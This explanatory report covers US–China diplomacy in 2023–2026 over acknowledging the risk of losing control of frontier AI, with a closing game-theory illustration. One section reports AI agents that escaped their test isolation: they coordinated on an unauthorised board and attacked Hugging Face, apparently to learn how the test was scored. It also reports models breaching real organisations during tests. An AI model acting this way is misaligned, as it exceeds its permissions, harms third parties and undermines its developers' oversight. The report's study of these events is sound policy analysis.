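# US–China acknowledgment of the risk of losing control of frontier AI

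## What it would mean for two governments to acknowledge the risk

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, and by late November 2026 both governments were saying publicly that people must stay in charge of those systems. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which quoted the state news agency Xinhua. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and head of the American side in the AI talks, said he expected the two countries to compare methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No joint text in which the two governments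 say that people could lose that control was publicly known. A joint acknowledgment would go further than promising to keep control, because both governments would be admitting, in wording they had agreed on, that control could fail.

### Loss of control, misuse and other dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. A single general-purpose model can write software and answer medical questions. Its developer can also set it up as an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and most of the worry about losing control concerns agents.

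Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), an account of three American policy specialists' trip to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss the subject, defines it in almost the same way, as systems becoming "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". Misalignment is a property of the system, but loss of control also depends on the people around it and the tools they have. If a model in a sealed test pursues the wrong goal, and its developers notice and retrain it, the model was misaligned but remained under their control. The two together are the serious case, because a misaligned system may then also evade correction.

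The definition does not specify scale. People might lose control of a few programs for an afternoon, or of something much larger permanently. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, was describing the larger case when he wrote on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His claim is a conjecture about systems that do not exist, and the incidents of 2026 are closer to the smaller case. Two governments could agree on the phrase while one was thinking of Wang's superintelligence and the other of a runaway program in a data centre.

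Misuse is harm that people do by using AI deliberately. Bessent has kept it separate from loss of control. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he listed uncontrollable autonomous agents as one possible subject for the talks and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as another. If a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pathogen, the model is doing what its users ask, and the remedies are restricted access and police work. An accident is unintended harm from a system that people can still correct, such as a hospital program that misreads scans until the staff switch it off.

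Military automation is different again, because commanders choose to hand decisions to a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, officers could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. In that case, the machine may be working as its designers intended.

These categories overlap in practice, since an accident that nobody can halt becomes a loss of control, but the distinctions matter when reading a diplomatic text. The Chinese account of the leaders' September meeting, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), describes the two countries jointly preventing "misuse and abuse" of AI and adds that AI must stay under human control. Neither phrase acknowledges that control might fail. Misuse is also easier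 for a government to acknowledge, because the culprit is usually somebody else. Acknowledging loss of control means admitting that systems built by its own companies could become dangerous with no enemy involved.

### From an official's remark to a joint statement

Two governments can acknowledge a risk together in several ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. A readout is an account of a meeting that one government publishes without agreeing on the text with the other.

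| Form | Whom it commits | What it takes to disown it |
|---|---|---|
| An official's remark | The speaker and, loosely, the speaker's government | Silence, or a correction from a colleague |
| A one-sided readout | The government that published it | Nothing from the other side, which never accepted the words; the publisher can stop repeating them |
| Parallel readouts with the same words | Each government, to its own text | New wording next time, though the other side can point to the old |
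| A fact sheet | The publishing government, to a list of results; the other only where it confirms them | The publisher must drop a result it has advertised; the other side need only decline to confirm it |
| A multilateral declaration | Every government that joined, as one among many | Withdrawal, or a claim that the text was aimed at others |
| A joint statement by the two leaders | Both leaders by name, to every word | An open break with one's own word |

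All of these fall short of a treaty. According to War on the Rocks, so do the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September. It says they have no enforcement or verification and are better judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

The most concrete claim of late 2026 represents the lowest level of acknowledgment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this, so the evidence for what China accepted is an American official's word. According to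 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. There is also no published definition of "major".

A speaker's seniority does not help much in judging whether a government has acknowledged the risk. Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that claim alongside Xi's own remarks during the visit about a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

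Readouts distinguish more carefully between what both governments agreed and what one leader said. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the "two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but Global Times attributes the sentence on human control only to Xi. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. China's position has at least been consistent. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had told American visitors in October that the two countries should ensure that AI development "remains under human control". This repetition makes the phrase Chinese policy, but it doesn't show that the United States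 has adopted it.

Publishing the same commitment separately gives two governments a limited way to hold each other to it. In November 2024, the US and China each published the commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in their own accounts of a leaders' meeting. If either dropped it, the other could point to the matching text.

Fact sheets look firmer than readouts because they list results, but a single government writes each one. The White House issued one after the September summit, and China's State Council published its own list a day later. The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, and both set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Yet the American text calls the subject "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI,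 while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A fact sheet therefore carries more weight than matching readouts only on the points that the other government repeats. Human control was not one of those points in September. The Chinese readout included it, but the American passages that War on the Rocks compares with that readout mention the dialogue and the channel instead.

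A multilateral declaration is one text that many governments accept, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which the United States and China both joined in 2023. Signing alongside many others is easier for each government but weakens the commitment. The United States and China also disagree about the venue. China's foreign ministry spokesman told reporters after the September summit that Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted by Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A text between only the two governments avoids this disagreement.

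The top of the scale was within reach on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration whose fourth point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the main difference between the published versions is the order of the names. It also reports that Ronald Reagan used the nuclear sentence in his 1984 State of the Union address, and that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in Geneva less than two years later, in November 1985.

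The declaration does not mention AI. This is weak evidence of a refusal, since a three-way text with Russia was an odd place for a statement between the two leading AI powers. But the declaration does show that the leaders were willing to name a catastrophic danger in shared wording on the same day they discussed AI.

### Why the subject reached diplomats in 2026

Four people who attended the first official US–China talks on AI, in Switzerland in May 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said his counterparts found "misalignment and loss of control" a bit abstract. He added that the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks when it took office.

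Claude Mythos Preview brought the US and Chinese governments back to talks on AI. Anthropic, the American company that made the model, restricted access to it in the spring of 2026 because of what it could do. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to penetrate government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Later that week Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue between their governments. The officials' account is good evidence that Mythos prompted the talks, because it comes from people involved. But the alarm was mainly about misuse, meaning what someone with such a model could break into, and the question of whether the talks should also cover loss of control remained unsettled.

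The July breach bore directly on that question. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported on 26 August. The agents were taking part in a test of their cyber skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

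The Hugging Face breach fits the working definition of misalignment, since hundreds of agents worked towards something their developer had not intended. It was not misuse, because no one had told the agents to attack. The loss of control was partial. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own systems until a week after it ended, which was a failure of oversight, but the company could act once it knew.

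Other cases followed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests were misconfigured, so human error played a larger part and the case is closer to an accident. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. OpenAI's agents also reached government websites. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says they broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, but the Associated Press, writing in September about the American sites, had said only that the agents "probed" them.

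Chinese specialists drew on this record too. Writing from Tsinghua University in early September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the growing number of incidents with frontier systems made it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit agenda by mid-September. The evidence linking the July breach to the September agreement is weaker than the evidence linking Mythos to the May talks. It consists of the timing and the inclusion of uncontrollable agents in Bessent's list. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that Trump himself has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

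The September agreement created a channel for "incidents" without defining the term. Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, Stan reported. The Hugging Face breach would be a hard case under that test because the attacking agents and the victim both belonged to companies based in the United States, and no state was involved. If the two governments had named loss of control as a shared danger, there would be a clear reason to tell Beijing about such an event. Without that, each side can decide for itself whether such an event concerns the other. The next round of the dialogue, set for 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, is the first chance to define "incident".

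## What Washington and Beijing have said together since 2023

US and Chinese leaders first discussed AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first talks dedicated to AI, and Biden and Xi discussed it again in Lima that November. Donald Trump and Xi discussed it three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. None of these meetings produced a joint statement on AI, so the record consists of what each government published or said on its own.

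| Meeting | American words | Chinese words | Form of acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | The leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks | Government talks on AI, as one item in a list of agreed areas of dialogue | Separate readouts that match only on holding talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange on "AI safety and risk management", and American concern about misuse, including China's | An "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views on the risks of AI" | Separate readouts |
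| Lima, November 2024 | The need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment | Parallel readouts with the same words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet | The leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI | Officials' remarks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for "SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI"; in a separate readout, "AI must be kept under human control" | Matching fact sheets on the dialogue and the channel; a one-sided readout on human control |
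| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview: SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | The countries should "guard against safety risks" and keep AI under human control | An official's remark on military AI; a one-sided readout on human control |

### From Woodside to Lima

In its readout of 15 November 2023, the White House said the two governments would hold talks because advanced AI systems carry risks. China's readout listed the talks alongside other areas of cooperation, such as counternarcotics, and gave no reason for them. The White House's phrase "advanced AI systems" could cover loss of control, but it did not name that risk. Still, the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside that the two capitals needed an emergency channel for AI. The two governments announced one nearly three years later.

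The Geneva talks on 14 May 2024 followed from the leaders' agreement at Woodside. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), a commentary in China Daily, described the talks as a way to carry out that agreement and keep risks under control. China's State Council reported that the two delegations compared their views of AI's risks and their measures for governing it, and discussed how to promote AI's development. The Chinese side argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

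Zhang (2024), in *Beijing, Washington take steps to raise awareness on AI*, wrote that both sides had acknowledged that AI poses "both opportunities and risks". This comes close to a shared acknowledgment, but it covers only risk in general and was reported by one side's state-owned press. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, as observers had expected, according to China-US Focus, an online magazine about US–China relations. Both governments nonetheless said they were satisfied with the chance to exchange views.

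According to the Los Angeles Times, the American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed when the Chinese side turned from runaway AI to export controls. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed part of this after the meeting, saying that China had taken a stern position on American AI restrictions. The ministry described the discussion of the risks themselves as professional, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. The claim that the Chinese delegation dismissed the risk of losing control therefore rests on four unnamed attendees, who spoke two years later to a newspaper that told the story from the American delegation's point of view. The claim is plausible, and Jake Sullivan's recollection supports it, but no published Chinese record confirms it.

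The choice of delegates may explain some of the difficulty. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. On the Chinese side, the agencies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet played only a supporting role. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also traces the stall to the make-up of the delegations, and advises both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. Better experts might have made the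 discussion of runaway AI less abstract, but they would have had no power over export controls, a dispute between the governments that would have come up whoever attended.

The two former American officials who spoke on the record disagree about whether the Chinese attitude was sincere. Sullivan thought it was, because Chinese planners cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about building the most general system possible. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists watch the American industry closely. Xi's later calls for human control reflect a change of mind if Sullivan is right, but may reflect only a change of tactics if Remler is.

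Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported the affirmation, which was a stronger form of agreement than anything they had said about AI at Woodside or Geneva. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". The White House readout also said that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

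The nuclear sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times described it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors, communications and planning tools that inform that decision, and a government could use AI in all of those while a person still gave the order. The sentence also does not acknowledge a danger. The two leaders could promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches without believing that any AI system was likely to escape control. Still, Lima is the only place in the record between the two governments where Washington has published the words "human control" as its own.

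### The Beijing summit and the months after it

Eighteen months passed before the two presidents took up AI again. Ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, analysts at Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that the two sides were considering an agenda of three risks, one of which was unexpected failures or loss of control. According to the Los Angeles Times, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about an AI channel at the summit but had not decided how formal the channel should be.

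The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (17 May 2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, two new boards for trade and investment, and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that two days later, in answer to a reporter's question, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held constructive exchanges and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted that this confirmed what Bessent had already said. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving human civilisation, but mentioned no danger, so Beijing belongs at the bottom of the scale. Loss of control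 had apparently been considered for the agenda, but the officials who publicly described the result spoke only of a dialogue.

The dialogue then became part of economic diplomacy. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that Bessent would lead the American side and that the talks would cover models that could reshape military power, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upend labour markets. Trump confirmed the plan two days later. The reported topics did not include AI systems that their own developers could not stop. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had exchanged views on AI that month during trade consultations. The Fudan analysts had predicted in the spring that the talks would lean towards trade issues. The American side had run the Geneva talks as a security matter.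 The 2026 talks looked more like the broad pillar of the relationship that Geopolitechs thought Beijing had wanted in 2024.

### The Washington summit

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI always under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump only named AI as a subject for discussion, together with security and technology. The Business Times called this the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. That description is generous, since Trump did not endorse the warnings, and neither leader set out a joint plan or said what safeguards he had in mind, as EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI* pointed out.

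The leaders then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office, and China's Foreign Ministry published its readout first. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Xi urges the two countries to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". That phrase was probably aimed at export controls. The call to prevent "misuse and abuse" and the demand for human control come immediately afterwards.

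According to the same Chinese readout, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. If he said this, it is one of the broadest statements of the stakes attributed to him, but the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. Two days before the meeting, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. On the day of the meeting, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. His own public statements were so different that it would be a mistake to count the Chinese readout as an American acknowledgment.

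The written results were firmer. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the White House's list, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, and "in November" in the Chinese one, which ChinaTechNews quotes. Apart from that and the name for the technology, the passages on the dialogue and the incident channel are so similar that officials probably negotiated them line by line. Both governments would therefore find it hard to deny that they had agreed to discuss AI's risks. But the shared wording identifies none of those risks and gives benefits equal weight. Neither of the quoted passages mentions human control, although Xi had used the phrase in public and in private that day.

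### Shenzhen and the missing November session

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose, speaking in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes exchanges between the two countries. According to his prepared remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the talks would help guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents.

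Testing before release bears directly on loss of control, because a developer can still correct a model it has not yet released. The worry about misunderstanding seems to concern a different risk, that one government might mistake the other's AI accident for an attack. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. His speech came closer to Xi's language than anything else an American official had said during the year, but it described what he expected the talks to do, and Beijing did not help write it.

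Three separate claims came out of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, and news reports have tended to run them together.

Xi's statement is the best documented. In his sentence on human control, as Global Times quoted it from Xinhua, he also called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks. *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes the same point. In its September readout, China had asked the two countries to prevent "misuse and abuse". "Safety risks" is a wider phrase and can include a system that fails with nobody misusing it. The change might be deliberate, but two readouts are not enough to establish a trend, and the Chinese word for safety also means security. Beijing presented the statement as Xi's own and did not say that Trump had accepted it.

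Bessent's claim about military decisions, made to CNBC and reported by The Straits Times, contains two different thresholds. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" would apply even to the choice of a single target, while banning autonomy in "major military actions" would still allow it in smaller ones. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person who approves a machine's list of targets is involved. The Lima commitment used "control" and covered only one decision, and both governments published it. Bessent's version covers far more but, as VOA noted, appears in no written statement from the talks. It also concerns what commanders delegate to machines, so even a written version would not acknowledge that a system might escape its developers' control.

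Trump's talk of joint guardrails is the hardest of the three to assess. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest. BigGo Finance aggregates other outlets' news, and its report identifies no measure that would count as a guardrail. Trump's language had changed, however. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he was claiming joint ones. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a position compatible with guardrails if they are bilateral and few.

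The AI dialogue was due to meet again in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, but no public report of a session had appeared by 3 December. Other US–China talks went ahead that month. Defence officials held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A farm-trade group under the new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Beijing appears willing to publicise routine meetings quickly, and it published an account of the Geneva talks in 2024. The lack of any report on the AI dialogue therefore suggests that the session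 was delayed, though the two sides may have met without announcing it.

Both governments may instead regard the deadline as met. When the September fact sheet appeared, The Korea Times took the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. On that reading, a few minutes of conversation between the presidents would satisfy the text, without anyone having defined an incident or decided who answers the channel. Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

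### How the two governments changed places

In Geneva, American officials raised loss of control, and by their account Chinese officials changed the subject. By the autumn of 2026, Xi was asking Trump at every meeting to keep AI under human control, and Trump was promising to resist global rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's fear at the Shenzhen talks that regulation would hamper innovation with Xi's desire for safeguards.

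Both governments' positions have changed, but Washington's changed more. The United States replaced its president, and with him the officials who had made runaway AI a priority. Xi led China throughout, and much of his government's position stayed the same. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance in 2024 and still wanted it there in September 2026. In Geneva it complained about American technology restrictions, and it did so again when the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi's interest in an emergency channel also goes back at least to Woodside. But he now raises human control over AI as a whole, not only in nuclear weapons, nearly every time he discusses AI with an American president.

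American officials in 2024 wanted to discuss how a system might escape its developers. Xi has asked for AI to stay under human control, but he has not publicly told Trump that it might not, or described how that could happen, so the two governments have not simply exchanged positions. In 2026, the closest American position to the 2024 one is Bessent's. He included uncontrollable autonomous agents in his list of possible subjects, although the president he works for had called fears about AI a hoax. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to take up the question could therefore find an American counterpart willing to discuss it, but would have reason to doubt whether Bessent could get Trump's signature.

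## The case for a joint statement on loss of control

Advocates of a joint statement were asking for both presidents' signatures before the September summit. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed five results for the coming AI talks. The last was a joint statement in which Trump and Xi would affirm their concern about misalignment and loss of control. They would also commit to discussing how to pace the frontier, that is, to moderate the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

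The Center's other four proposals were more practical. It wanted a "red phone" channel for urgent AI safety concerns, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, and a working group with a date for its next meeting. It also wanted both countries to declare jointly that they would publish their latest research on keeping models under control and on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Of the five proposals, the September summit produced only the channel, along with a promise of another exchange instead of a working group.

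The Center argued that none of this requires the two governments to trust each other, only that both understand how severe the danger is. It reasoned that a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. It also argued that Beijing probably worries less about Chinese companies, which the government believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Some evidence supports the first point. Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Party control, and that an American official thought it accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. The claim that Beijing worries more about American companies is the Center's own inference.

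For the American side, the Center pointed to the licensing system for frontier models that the Trump administration had quietly set up over the summer, despite its dislike of regulation. The system shows that the administration will act when a model alarms it, though the alarm was mostly about misuse.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay published after he left the White House, Jake Sullivan (2026) argued that the more intensely two countries compete over AI, the more they need to talk about its dangers. He listed terrorists with new weapons, military systems that escalate a conflict by accident, and a market crash caused by automated trading. He put a misaligned system that threatens humanity last, as something one can imagine "looking further ahead". A reader who doubts the danger of losing control could therefore still accept his case for talks.

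Sullivan also explained why AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms, the same model can be used for both science and harm, and competing private companies build the technology in the United States. He concluded that governments should start early, because arms control took years to build. These difficulties matter less for a joint statement than for a treaty, because acknowledging a danger requires no inspection.

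### What the sentence is supposed to do

Advocates expect a shared sentence to do four different things, and the case for some of them is better than for others.

A joint statement would show each government that the other sees the danger. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought this had only recently become possible. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he noted that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had tested models for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his own company's. An opinion piece in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), says the purpose is to let each side see what the other fears, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration.

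Each government can learn that the other sees the danger without a joint text, as the American reaction to the spy chief's article shows. A joint text could add common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and knows that the other is aware of this. Bessent and Trump disagree about the danger, so Xi cannot now tell which American position is official. A text with Trump's name on it would at least make that clear.

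The sentence would also give officials at home permission to work on the problem. In mid-September, Trump's advisers were still divided over whether to negotiate with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Center for American Progress wrote that important groups might not take up pacing until either government called it a priority, or at least a possibility. It suggested that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. It cited Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, who called honesty about such events a "huge way to influence China". An official who wanted to give that briefing could cite a presidential text as authority.

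Chinese experts have gone further on loss of control than their government's published positions. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue on AI, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao Qian wrote that Track II talks between the two countries had covered loss of control, and that many experts on both sides had similar concerns about where AI was heading. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, wrote that neither country can handle the risk of losing control of advanced systems alone, and hoped that a focus on shared risks would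 turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". Sun expects the unofficial talks to build a consensus that official talks can use. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the unofficial talks with preparing the Geneva meeting of 2024. Xiao and Sun both work at an institution that runs these talks, so their accounts are good evidence of what the experts discuss but weaker evidence that officials listen.

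A common threshold for incidents is the most practical of the four benefits. Xiao warned that governments may mistake a system's failure for a hostile act. A channel reduces that danger only if both sides use it for the same events, and the specialists VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about which events those would be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face meets Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

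If the two governments named loss of control as a shared danger, they would have a reason to prefer Triolo's test, though officials would still have to choose the threshold. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, or it would have nothing to pass on.

The American delegation that visited Shanghai and Beijing in April brought a method for use before anything has gone badly wrong. It borrowed "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies, whose analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a crisis and then watch for them. Kelly and colleagues described cooperation on loss of control as "a strategic choice", not a concession, and warned that if Americans stayed away, others would write the frameworks without them. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state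 think tank, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks.

Finally, later commitments could build on the sentence. Sullivan cites the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which took more than a year to negotiate even though hardly anyone would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Beijing was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan values the result as proof that the two countries can manage risks together while they compete.

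Sun wants to build on the Lima sentence by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and by extending it to other strategic weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent describes it, is an unwritten step toward extending it to other weapons. An admission that control over AI could fail would take a separate negotiation, and Lima is poor evidence of how hard that would be.

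### When words could change a race

A game with invented payoffs illustrates when a joint statement could affect what governments do. Two governments each choose whether to restrain frontier AI development or race ahead. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

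Each government does best if both restrain and worst if it restrains alone. If the other government restrains with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* exceeds two thirds.

Suppose each government thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to show restraint. Both will race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 4 if both showed restraint. If a joint statement raised each side's estimate to 70 per cent, the expected payoff would be 2.8 for restraint and 2.7 for racing, so both would choose restraint even though their preferences had not changed.

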